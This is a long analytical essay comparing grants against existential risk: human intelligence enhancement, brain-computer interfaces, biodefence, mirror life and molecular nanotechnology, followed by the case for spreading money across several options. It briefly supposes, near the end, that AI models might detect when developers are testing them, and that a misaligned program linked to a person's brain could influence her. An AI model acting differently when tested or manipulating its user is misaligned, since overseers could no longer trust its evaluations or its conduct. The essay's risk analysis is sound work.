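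Going from 1,024 connections to a million would take about ten doublings. Stevenson and Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled roughly every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, ten doublings would take about 70 years. Commercial investment might speed up progress, but a funder should not assume this without evidence.

Connecting two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections. That is some 10,000, which is three or four doublings away. The two people could exchange thoughts faster than by speaking, and might share hunches that neither could put into words. TsviBT thinks this is worth trying, but he isn't sure that it would make anyone much better at philosophy. Two mathematicians who are stuck on the same problem may still be stuck after their brains are connected.

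Musk hopes instead that interfaces could let people keep pace with AI by merging with it. A fast connection would let someone give instructions to an AI system and receive answers more quickly, but the person would still think at the speed of a human brain. A chess player with a perfect connection to a far stronger chess program would win by playing its moves, and her own ideas would only make the result worse. If the program's goals differed from hers, the connection would not fix that, and it might give the program more ways to influence her. Merging therefore requires AI that is already aligned.

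### Whether more intelligence would lower the risk

Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, we should ask whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present level is about the best. If they can't, their view probably comes from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the way things are.

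TsviBT applies the test to existential risk. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that today's level of intelligence being exactly the safest is implausible, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. He acknowledges that this is not really a proof.

His first step is easier to dispute than it looks. Ord estimates that the existential risk from AI is about a thousand times the risk from natural pandemics. If people today are only just clever enough to build dangerous AI, as Dai believes, then a slightly less clever humanity might never build it. It would be worse at dealing with plagues and the nuclear weapons it already has, but Ord estimates that those dangers are smaller. Someone can therefore pass the reversal test by saying that less intelligence would be safer, at least for the next century.

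Another way to pass the reversal test is to argue that the change itself is dangerous. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, in which TsviBT collects the arguments against his own position, points out that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change could weaken whatever ability society has to control dangerous technology. Countries might also quarrel over enhancement when they should be negotiating about AI. This is a fair answer, because the test requires only a reason to prefer the present level, and the danger of rapid change is one.

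TsviBT expects smarter people to speed up progress most in fields that depend on difficult new ideas, such as research into new kinds of AI. Regulation depends more on patient explanation, negotiation and time for politicians to change their minds, and a few thousand geniuses would not make other people do these things much faster.

Alignment research also needs difficult ideas, but it may benefit less than capabilities research from extra talent. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments at once and combine the results. Alignment researchers often make progress by learning why a whole class of solutions fails, and newcomers have to understand those failures before they can contribute. TsviBT therefore thinks that many fairly clever people would mainly help capabilities research, while a few extraordinary ones might help alignment.

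Suppose, with invented numbers, that unsafe AGI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of research on both, AGI would arrive in 15 years and the solution in 20. AGI would still come first, and governments would have half as long to react. If enhancement doubled the speed of alignment research but made capabilities research only 1.3 times as fast, AGI would take about 23 years and the solution would come first. Enhancement therefore has to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, in this example by a factor of at least four-thirds.

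TsviBT replies that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, just as a surgeon has to know where to cut but anyone with a knife can do harm. AI developers can also learn from many failed attempts to build AGI but may get only one attempt to align it, so alignment depends much more on careful thought in advance. This explains why alignment needs brilliant people. But if safe AI requires every idea that unsafe AI does and several more, producing ideas faster will bring unsafe AI first unless people choose not to build it.

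The timing of enhancement makes this problem worse. Enhanced children can help only if AGI is still decades away when they are born. AGI could be that far off because today's methods stop working and it needs new ideas, which brilliant people would supply. Or governments could have restricted the largest data centres. The main danger would then come from research that people can do on ordinary computers, and very clever people would be the best at it.

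### What very intelligent people choose to do

The case for enhancement therefore depends largely on whether smarter people would want to reduce the risk. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that the evidence so far is discouraging. The commenter estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145. Almost none of them work on the danger from AI, and the mathematician Terence Tao is among those who don't. They might not have heard of it ten years ago, but that is a much weaker explanation now. The commenter concludes that intelligence does little for "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them.

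A commenter questioned the figure of 11 million, which seems to be based on the assumption that every country has the same distribution of scores as the rich countries where psychologists standardised the tests. The commenter's later estimates ranged from about 1 million to 7.5 million. The lower estimates make little difference to the argument, since only about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025.

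But a low percentage does not show that intelligence is irrelevant. Suppose only a tenth of those 1,100 people have an IQ above 145. If there are 11 million such people in the world, as the commenter originally said, they would still be about 70 times as likely as the average person to work on AI safety. However, they are also far more likely than average to work on making AI more capable, where there are many more jobs and much higher pay. Unless that changes, most enhanced researchers who went into AI would probably work on that too.

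TsviBT replied that the commenter had raised a good question, which he was still thinking through. He still expected enhancement to be valuable, but he also saw great value in good parenting and a culture that helps gifted children develop sound judgement. He had argued in his earlier essay that smarter developers would grasp the danger more easily. Most people recoil from a needle that has just been in someone with HIV, even though they can't see the virus, because they understand how it spreads. Developers who understood AGI equally well might feel the same way about building it. He admits that very clever people can also be good at deceiving themselves, especially about distant dangers and profitable work.

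A related worry is that enhancement would increase ability without wisdom. TsviBT compares this with giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. A practical reason for the concern is that scientists can only select for traits they can measure, and they can measure IQ much more easily than patience, humility or good judgement. According to TsviBT, alignment depends on those other traits more than capabilities research does.

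He replies in part 1 that wisdom is a difficult mental task, so more intelligent people should be able to become wiser. This is probably true of some kinds of wisdom, such as foreseeing the effects of a policy. It is less convincing for humility, because someone who has been cleverer than everyone around them since childhood may have had little practice at being wrong.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a broader version of this argument in 2008. They pointed out that it is easier to do great harm than great good, and that as knowledge grows, more people become able to make weapons of mass destruction. If even a tiny fraction of them want to use such weapons, making everyone more intelligent could be disastrous. They concluded that improving people's moral character is urgent, and that improving intelligence without also improving character may do more harm than good.

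The argument applies well to engineered pathogens, because one skilled person might cause a catastrophe. It gives less reason to single out enhancement, because schools and the internet also spread dangerous knowledge, and AI may soon help an ordinary attacker more than an extra 30 IQ points would. An enhancement programme for a few hundred children would add few potential attackers to a world of eight billion people. A programme open to everyone would add many more, but also more people able to design defences.

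The worked example allows for such dangers by setting h at 2 basis points. The grant has a 1.5% chance (0.05 × 0.3) of producing a method in time that would not otherwise exist. If all the harm came from success, an h of 2 basis points would mean that success added about 1.3 percentage points of risk. The average benefit of success is 5 points, because c is 50% and e is 10 points. If success added more than about 1.7 points of risk, AI safety research would rank above enhancement, and if it added more than 5, the grant would do more harm than good. On Ord's estimate of 10% for AI risk, adding 1.7 points would raise the risk to just under 12%. A sceptic with modest doubts about how enhanced people would behave could therefore prefer another option, but would need very strong doubts to think enhancement harmful.

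### Interfaces and permanent tyranny

Jack Rafferty argued in 2020 that brain-computer interfaces could help a totalitarian government last indefinitely. Dictatorships have usually ended because of revolts, coups, defeat in war or a change of heart among their leaders. A government that could read its citizens' thoughts would learn of a plot before the plotters acted. If it could also send signals to their brains, it might reward loyalty directly and make people stop wanting to rebel. If such a government controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign power to remove it.

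A thousand electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement cannot do anything like this. A government would also have to perform brain surgery on millions of people, when it can already watch them far more cheaply with cameras, telephones and AI. But it might not need to control everyone, since implants in a few thousand officers and officials could be enough to prevent a coup.

Interfaces that might improve thinking would need far more connections than medical ones and would have to send signals to many parts of the brain, which would also make them more useful to a tyrant. Funders could reduce this danger by supporting devices that their owners can switch off and laws against making an implant a condition of work. They could also leave the field to medical companies, which already have a strong commercial reason to add electrodes.

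### Eugenics, consent and unequal access

Many people object to genetic enhancement regardless of its effect on existential risk, most often because they consider it eugenics. In the twentieth century, governments in the United States, Germany, Sweden and elsewhere sterilised people they considered unfit, and the Nazi regime went on to murder disabled people. Supporters of reprogenetics answer that, unlike those governments, they want to give parents a choice.

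The distinction answers only some forms of the charge. If most families at a good school had selected their embryos, others might feel they had to do the same. Some disabled people also object to the message that lives like theirs should be avoided. The existential risk argument creates a further difficulty, because it rests on valuing the children for what they could do for humanity. A government that believed humanity's survival depended on them would have a reason to pressure parents. *HIA and X-risk part 2* itself warns that a regime willing to force enhancement on people might also force them to work on AGI.

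A future child cannot consent to being selected or edited as an embryo, whereas an adult can consent to an implant or a drug. Defenders of these practices point out that no child consents to its genes, parents or schooling. For embryo selection, they can add that the child is not made worse off, since a different choice would have led to a different child. That second argument doesn't work for editing, which changes an embryo that might have been born anyway. An editing mistake could cause lifelong illness and pass to later generations. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him, and a court later sent him to prison.

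TsviBT suggests that parents could also choose genes that make a child exceptionally healthy and sane. The child would then have a reason to be glad of the decision, but would still not have consented to it. The suggestion also doesn't address a burden specific to this proposal: the children would grow up knowing that their parents and their parents' donors expect them to save the world. Some will want other careers, such as music, and a programme that respected them would have to let them pursue those. Funders should therefore expect fewer alignment researchers than enhanced children, perhaps far fewer.

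Unequal access is a problem for both justice and safety. IVF is expensive, and the first strong enhancement methods would cost much more. Rich families could gain an advantage that their children then pass on, which might start the caste system that Cremer and Kemp fear. TsviBT thinks enhancement should become available to everyone once the costly early stages are over. He also thinks wide access would be safer, because most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, and a more capable majority would be better at restraining the few who do.

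If access is wide, people who support enhancement to reduce existential risk can't reserve the technology for those who promise to work on alignment. TsviBT accepts this drawback and considers such a restriction impractical and ethically troubling. A funder can still influence what enhanced people do by funding good teaching about AI risk and well-paid jobs in alignment. Both would also attract gifted people living today, and neither requires new biology.

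## Biotechnology and nanotechnology

Human enhancement could change a great deal but probably won't be ready in time. Most biodefence tools already exist, but each would remove only a small part of existential risk. Advanced nanotechnology is harder to judge than either, because nobody knows whether it is possible, when it would arrive or whether it would make the world safer.

### How biodefence works

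An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks when they infect fewer than one. As a made-up example, suppose each person with a new virus infects three others, and that cleaner indoor air and protective masks each halve that number. Either measure alone would leave it at 1.5, so the outbreak would still grow, but together they would cut it to 0.75 and the outbreak would die out.

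Early detection helps because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days sooner has 1/32 as many cases. Hospitals mostly test for diseases they already know, so they can miss a new one. Sequencing all the genetic material in sewage could reveal a new disease before many people are ill.

Companies that make DNA to order can prevent some attacks by comparing each order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. This works well only if nearly all suppliers do it.

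Vaccines and drugs take longest to arrive, but developers can shorten the wait by preparing a general template that needs only a small change for each new disease. Until they arrive, the people who run power stations and water works need enough protection to keep working. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) suggest testing this protection cheaply, for example by paying a bounty to companies that provide essential services for a year without their staff catching flu.

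Biodefence projects often have a medium chance of success because people can test them against ordinary diseases. A hospital can compare infections in wards with and without air filters, whereas nobody can yet test an alignment method on a superintelligence. However, a measure that works against flu may fail against a pathogen designed to defeat it.

The effect on extinction risk is smaller because killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. A pathogen would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and outlast every countermeasure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept these points but think some risk remains. Disease seems to have wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island, and the Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after contact with Europeans.

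In the worked example, a successful biodefence project lowers existential risk by 0.3 percentage points. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 3%. If all of that risk falls in the half of futures where nothing else has made pandemics harmless, the risk in those futures is 6%, and the project would remove 5% of it. To match the 5.5 basis points expected from enhancement, the project would have to remove about 8%. A funder who knows of an unusually good biodefence project could easily believe it would remove that much.

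### What protection would cost

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimal international standards. The World Bank had put the cost at $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years, and expected the improvements to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated the cost to about $250 billion for a century of protection. They assumed this spending would reduce extinction risk from disease by only 1%, because an attacker capable of threatening humanity would probably plan for medical defences.

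They calculated the cost per year of life saved as C ÷ (N × L × R), where C is the cost, N is the expected number of disasters in a century, L is the years of life lost in each, and R is the proportion of the risk removed. For extinction, L is 10¹⁶, roughly the loss if humanity could otherwise have kept a population of ten billion for more than a million years.

They used three estimates of N. The first comes from the 2008 conference survey. For the second, they put the worldwide chance that research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic at 0.016% to 0.8% a year, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". They extrapolated the third from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. The right-hand column below converts their results into the cost of a basis point.

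| Basis of the estimate | Extinction risk over a century | Cost per year of life | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $125 billion to $5 trillion |
| Dangerous research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $31 trillion to $1,600 trillion |
| Past wars and attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $18 trillion to $50 trillion |

The last two columns seem to support opposite conclusions. A year of life for $5 is very cheap, but $125 billion per basis point is about 40 times NunoSempere's upper limit for an option worth considering. The cost per year of life is low only because the estimate counts 10¹⁶ years of future life, which would make any other way of reducing existential risk look cheap too. Health systems are worth improving because they save people from ordinary epidemics, but a funder who wants to prevent extinction should look for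 something more specific.

If future generations are left out, the result depends on which risk estimate is right. Using the survey estimate and discounting future benefits by 1% a year, Millett and Snyder-Beattie get a cost of $770 to $30,000 per year of life saved, which compares well with medical spending in rich countries. The other two estimates give at least $110,000, so ordinary healthcare would be better value.

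They also expect that there are much cheaper ways to reduce the extreme risks. In 2017, the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and cost about $77 million. They favour diagnostics that work on any pathogen and contingency plans for the worst cases.

The $100 million grant in the worked example is expected to cost $28 million per basis point, but that figure relies on Ord's 3% risk estimate. If extinction risk from disease were 0.014%, and success still removed a twentieth of the risk in the futures that matter, the cost would be about $6 billion per basis point.

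### Stopping the most dangerous research

Governments can also reduce risk by not funding work that creates it. In July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that prohibits federal funding for research whose possible benefits it considers too small to justify the danger. According to Clemson University, this covers work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. Projects that might do so can still get federal money, but only after an independent review.

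Critics in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) warn that losing carefully regulated research could leave the country less ready for new outbreaks. The size of the restriction's benefit is also uncertain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States, and estimated that ending all of the US research would reduce existential risk over a century by at most 0.2 basis points, and by less if some of the work moved abroad. That is small, but the restriction costs the government almost nothing, so it could still be worthwhile if the critics are wrong about preparedness.

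The worked example sets the added risk from biodefence (h) to zero. This is reasonable for air filters, but a vaccine project that needs a more dangerous pathogen to test its product could easily have an h large enough to matter.

### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, are another possible danger. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, and natural life mostly uses one of them. Proteins, for example, are made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution could not produce one, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

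They fear that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, and that natural predators might not eat them. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), adds that most existing antibiotics would not work against them. New drugs might protect people, but probably not all the animals and plants at risk. Mirror bacteria would find less food than natural bacteria, though Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) points out that many molecules have no mirror form and could feed either kind.

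The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that several of its authors had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal and changed their minds when they analysed the consequences, which makes the warning more credible. But their analysis relies on what biologists know about natural bacteria, since there are no mirror bacteria to study.

If the warning is right, almost all the benefit has to come from prevention. The research organisation RAND has proposed a prevention strategy, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. It argues that there may be few reliable early signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life.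 Detection could help to enforce a ban but would not cure infections.

Prevention looks unusually feasible because few people would lose by it. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but WHO thinks chemists could produce enough of them without mirror bacteria. The response has been quick for a technology that does not exist:

- ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy refuse to fund work aimed at mirror organisms.
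- The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, followed by regulation of key technologies.
- The UN Scientific Advisory Board called in March 2026 for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.
- The American funding policy of July 2026 explicitly covers the creation of mirror organisms.

Eleven days after that policy came out, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. That slightly understates what the United States had done, but the US policy is a rule about federal money and does not stop privately funded laboratories or other countries.

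Scientists disagree about how much mirror-life research to restrict. The blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) discusses two articles on the question that *Nature* published in September 2025. Some scientists want to prohibit only the creation of living mirror organisms, while others would also prohibit making mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a mirror cell build its proteins. The earlier limit might prevent some medical research, but under the later one, very little further work would separate a legal experiment from a catastrophe.

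They also disagree about how urgent the problem is. The 2024 authors thought mirror life was at least a decade away. Internazionale reports that it may come sooner, partly because scientists have since announced a simple synthetic cell that can feed, grow and replicate. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the authors believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria, but the summary of RAND's strategy mentions laboratories whose stated goal is to make a mirror cell.

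A ban would also have to last, and one with a 99% chance of surviving each year would have only a 74% chance of surviving thirty years. Since several organisations already support a moratorium, another grant to repeat the warning would probably achieve little. A grant might do more by helping scientists in rival countries, especially the United States and China, agree on rules and how to verify compliance.

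### Attackers and defenders with AI

AI could help attackers before it helps defenders. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI might give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. The White House's 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences still lets researchers use federal money for AI in biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a new group of officials who will monitor this use of AI. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, finds that people trying to make a bioweapon with AI still face many hurdles, but quotes an expert who expects the risk to be much higher within a year unless somebody intervenes.

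AI can also help defenders recognise an unfamiliar pathogen in sequencing data and design a vaccine against it, but factories still have to make the vaccine and clinics have to give it to people. Faster design may help an attacker more at first, because an attacker needs to succeed only once while defenders have to protect billions of people.

Suppose AI tripled the risk from engineered pandemics. If the biodefence project in the worked example still removed the same proportion of that risk, the grant's expected reduction would rise from 3.6 to 10.8 basis points, far ahead of both other options. If attackers could avoid two-thirds of the protection, the reduction would stay at 3.6. This possibility favours defences that don't depend on the specific pathogen. An air filter removes particles even if the virus is new, whereas a drug against one family of viruses may be useless against another.

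### What atomically precise manufacturing would do

Most of what scientists call nanotechnology is research on structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across, and has little to do with existential risk. The engineer Eric Drexler imagined a far more ambitious form of nanotechnology, in which machines build products by placing individual molecules, so that nearly every atom ends up where the designer wanted it.

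*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022) gives a more exact definition. The machines would be stiff, work in a vacuum and perform many operations per second. To have large consequences, they would also have to make a wide range of excellent products for at most $1,000 per kilogram, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of goods within three days. If the products included more machinery, and there were enough energy and raw material, one kilogram of machinery could grow to about 1,000 tonnes in 20 doublings, or two months.

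Such a technology could give ordinary citizens access to weapons of mass destruction, or give governments more dangerous weapons than they have now. Snodin counts "grey goo", in which self-replicating machines turn the world into copies of themselves, among these more dangerous weapons. The technology could also produce more powerful computers, which might bring AGI sooner. But governments might replace nuclear and biological weapons with new ones that are more useful in war and less likely to end humanity. Snodin is very unsure whether the technology would be good or bad overall.

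### Drexler against Smalley

The best-known technical dispute was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a co-winner of the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that a machine could not place atoms one at a time. Controlling a chemical reaction would mean holding many atoms at once, and there is no room for that many mechanical fingers because the fingers are made of atoms too. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers.

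Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as a ribosome joins amino acids into a protein. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He thought that without ribosomes or enzymes, pushing two molecules together would rarely cause the intended reaction. Drexler said that his designs needed neither water nor enzymes and controlled the reactions mechanically.

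The ribosome is a machine that builds useful things with atomic precision, so Smalley's objection does not rule out the whole idea. But nature has no example of the fast, stiff machines that Drexler described, and calculations suggesting they could work are much weaker evidence than a working part would be. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such machines might become. Snodin thinks that, despite some attention to the question, nobody has shown the technology to be impossible.

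### Snodin's probabilities

Snodin, who has a relevant PhD, had spent the equivalent of about nine months on the subject. He calls his figures very made up and unstable. Some of them are for "advanced nanotechnology", which includes any technology with capabilities similar to those of Drexler's version, even if it works differently. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, so it may arrive before AGI.

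| Question | Snodin's guess |
|---|---|
| Are Drexler's stiff, fast machines possible in principle? | 50% |
| Could they also be cheap and productive enough to have large consequences? | 5–25% |
| Is any form of advanced nanotechnology possible in principle? | 20–70% |
| Will it arrive by 2040, before transformative AI? | 1–2% |
| Will it arrive by 2040, after transformative AI? | 3% |

If advanced nanotechnology is possible, his median date for it is 2110. He guesses that scientists came about a tenth of the way to atomically precise manufacturing in 35 years. IBM moved single atoms with a microscope in 1989, and the technique has not improved much since. The early steps have few commercial uses, and he estimated that only $10 million to $100 million a year went to well-directed work. But because so little has been spent, nobody knows how fast a large, determined project would be, and AI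 is already making it easier to design proteins, which could become the first parts.

He expects many years of visible progress before the technology arrives, unlike RAND's picture of mirror life, so a funder could wait for warning signs before spending much. He recommended only that two or three people spend at least half their time on strategy, such as making better forecasts and deciding which breakthroughs to watch for. He did not want them to speed up the technology, and they would have to be careful even about discussing it in public, since a small field can grow quickly once it attracts attention.

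Very little work seems to have followed. In November 2022, Snodin and a colleague published *A new database of nanotechnology strategy resources*, which lists over 40 articles. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, draws heavily on his post. It says this could be among the best problems to work on for someone well suited to it, but is less urgent because the technology gets so little funding. Snodin, who now posts as Benedict Bruckamp, wrote in 2023 about other work on existential risk.

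### If AGI comes first

Snodin's 3% comes from multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that AI would then develop it by 2040. Many forecasters now think 16% is low. If the chance of transformative AI by 2040 were 80%, the same calculation would give 16% instead of 3%. The chance that nanotechnology comes before transformative AI would fall from 1–2% to roughly 0.2–0.5%, because people would be much less likely to have enough time to develop it themselves.

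Faster AI therefore makes advanced nanotechnology more likely but makes planning for it now less useful. Snodin thinks strategy work would probably matter much less after transformative AI, because the world would have changed so much. Aligned AI could also do that work better, and misaligned AI would be a disaster with or without nanotechnology.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 1.5% chance of arriving before AGI and would then carry a 5% existential risk. The total risk is 7.5 basis points. If $2 million of strategy research removed a hundredth of that risk, it would cost about $27 million per basis point, close to the price of biodefence in the worked example. If the chance of nanotechnology arriving first were only 0.3%, the same research would cost about $133 million per basis point. Funding a couple of researchers may still be worthwhile, but a $100 million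 programme would need far better evidence.

A long pause in AI development would make this work more valuable again. Nanotechnology would have more time to arrive before advanced AI, and limits on large data centres would not stop people from improving microscopes or designing proteins.

### The order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom recommended in 2002 that people slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a principle for governments and funders. They want decision-makers to consider how technologies affect one another, instead of judging each alone. A protective technology might defend against a dangerous one, make it safer or replace it. Their main example of a replacement is low-emission energy, which provides electricity with less climate damage. Making mirror molecules by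 chemical synthesis is a similar case, because it provides the drugs without creating mirror bacteria.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom again preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive the dangers of both.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and nanotechnology has a 5% chance if it arrives without a superintelligence to control it. The total risk is then 10% if superintelligence comes first and 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) if nanotechnology does.

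This assumes that the danger from superintelligence stays the same however late it arrives. If waiting gave researchers time to reduce that danger from 10% to 5%, developing nanotechnology first would be slightly safer, with a total risk of 9.75%. Bostrom recognised that extra preparation time could matter. But nanotechnology might provide less time than expected, because it could lead to faster computers that bring superintelligence sooner. His argument therefore supports holding back nanotechnology more clearly than it supports rushing AI.

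### Whether anyone can control the order

The main objection is that nobody can reliably choose which technology comes first. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can even tell decades ahead which one will be safer. For example, participants in the 2008 survey rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as superintelligence to cause extinction, and someone who had acted on that might have hurried AI to get protection from nanotechnology. Work on one technology can also advance another. Better protein design leads to new medicines, but it might also bring atomically precise manufacturing closer. If one country delays a profitable technology, another has more reason to pursue it.

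Sandbrink and colleagues think technological development can sometimes be predicted and controlled. Solar and wind power support their view, since governments set out to make them cheaper and largely succeeded. The objection is much stronger against slowing a technology than against hastening one. A funder trying to delay nanotechnology would need the cooperation of every country and company able to develop it, whereas a funder trying to improve air filters would need only a manufacturer. The filters would also prevent ordinary infections even if the feared pandemic never came.

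Mirror life is easier to delay than AI or nanotechnology, because it offers little profit and scientists who might have built it are asking everyone not to. If governments fail to agree to delay even mirror life, it will be very hard to believe that they can control the order in which more valuable technologies are developed.

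## Supporting several options instead of one

Someone with $10,000 to give could put it all into the option that looks best or divide it among several. The economist Steven Landsburg argues that dividing it is a mistake when the gift is small compared with what the recipients already have. His argument applies to most individual donors, but much less to a foundation with $100 million or to a community of funders.

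### The case for choosing one

Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, imagines a donor who plans to give to both CARE, a charity that fights hunger, and the American Cancer Society. If she learned that a stranger had just given $100 to CARE, she would still want to give to CARE herself. But her own $100 does no more to end hunger than the stranger's, so giving it is no better reason to switch to the American Cancer Society. Landsburg suspects that people who split their donations often do so because it feels good.

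*The one charity theorem* puts the argument mathematically. A small gift hardly changes how much good a charity does with its next dollar, so the total effect of several small gifts is roughly

u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃

where each x is the amount a charity receives and each u is the good it does per dollar. If the amounts have to add up to $10,000, the total is highest when the charity with the largest u gets everything. In the worked example, a small donor who contributes to the enhancement grant reduces risk at a rate of 5.5 basis points per $100 million. A donor who splits the same money equally among the three grants averages 4.7, which is 15% less.

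Uncertainty doesn't change this result, because the donor can use the expected value of each u. Investors spread their money mainly because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling it would help. That reason doesn't apply to existential risk, because the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Even a very cautious person who cares only about avoiding it should choose whatever lowers its probability the most.

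The argument fails if a gift is large enough to change u. *Philanthropic diversification* gives the example of a donor who gives a very large amount, or gives to a very small charity, until another charity would do more with the next dollar.

It can also fail if gifts affect one another. In a discussion of *On Charities and Linear Utility*, one participant points to the oral polio vaccine, which contains a live virus that can occasionally cause polio outbreaks. These tend to occur where few people have had the vaccine, so a gift that extends a vaccination campaign also makes the earlier doses safer. Another participant replies that such effects are too rare for most individual donors to worry about. That seems right for someone giving $100, but a foundation that pays for half a campaign should worry about them a great deal.

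### When a second option beats a bigger grant

Suppose a $50 million grant gives an option a 10% chance of success, and doubling the grant would raise that to 14%. If the funder instead spent the second $50 million on a different option with the same 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The second option would need only about a 4.4% chance of success to match the four percentage points gained by doubling the first grant.

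The comparison reverses if an option has a high minimum cost. If a working laboratory costs $100 million, splitting $100 million equally between two laboratories leaves both unfinished.

For n independent options that each have a chance p of success, when a single success is enough, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The middle column of the table shows the results of this formula when each option has a 10% chance of working. In the right-hand column, each option also has a 10% chance overall, but the options share a possible cause of failure. There is a 50% chance that none of them can work, and otherwise each has a 20% chance.

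| Number of options | Chance of at least one success, if independent | With a shared cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

Ten options usually cost ten times as much as one, so the 65% for ten options is not an argument for spreading money. The ten add an average of 6.5 percentage points each, compared with 10 for a single option. The tenth adds only 3.9 points, because there is already a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine has succeeded. Spreading money is better only when the same amount would achieve less if it all went to one option, as in the comparison between 14% and 19%.

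The harm each new option adds doesn't shrink as the number of options grows. Suppose that one success would lower existential risk by 100 basis points, and that each option adds 5 basis points of risk whether or not it succeeds. The first option, with a 10% chance of success, is worth 5 basis points (10 − 5). The seventh is barely worth having. The eighth does more harm than good, because it raises the chance of success by only 4.8 percentage points, and the resulting 4.8 basis point reduction in risk is smaller than the 5 basis points the option adds.

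The shared cause in the right-hand column limits the chance of success to 50%, however many options the funder supports. Real options often share causes of failure. If AGI arrives in 2030, every plan that depends on enhanced children fails, whether their parents used embryo selection or gene editing. Ten alignment methods might all work only if a model can't detect when its developers are testing it, so a funder who backs all ten is making much the same bet each time.

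In such cases it may be better to work on the shared cause of failure than to add options. An eleventh option would raise the chance of at least one success from 45% to about 46%. If a grant could instead remove the shared cause, so that each of the ten options had a 20% chance in every possible world, that chance would rise to 89%. Even when nobody can remove the cause, asking why all ten options would fail together can lead to a project more valuable than any of them.

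### Learning by trying

A funder who supports several options can find out which is most promising before spending the rest of the budget. Suppose a funder has $100 million and a choice of two methods. One works and the other is useless, but nobody knows which. The working method has a 20% chance of success with $100 million and an 18% chance with $90 million. If the funder guesses and spends everything on one method, the chance of success is 10%. If the funder first spends $10 million on each method and learns which one works, the remaining $80 million brings that method's total to $90 million, and the chance of success is 18%.

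This depends on the trials giving a clear answer. If the funder learned nothing from them, it would still have to guess and would have spent $10 million on the wrong method half the time, so the chance of success would be 9%.

Nobody will observe how much existential risk a trial removed, but many options have earlier steps that people can check, such as growing a human egg from a stem cell. Alignment methods have fewer such steps.

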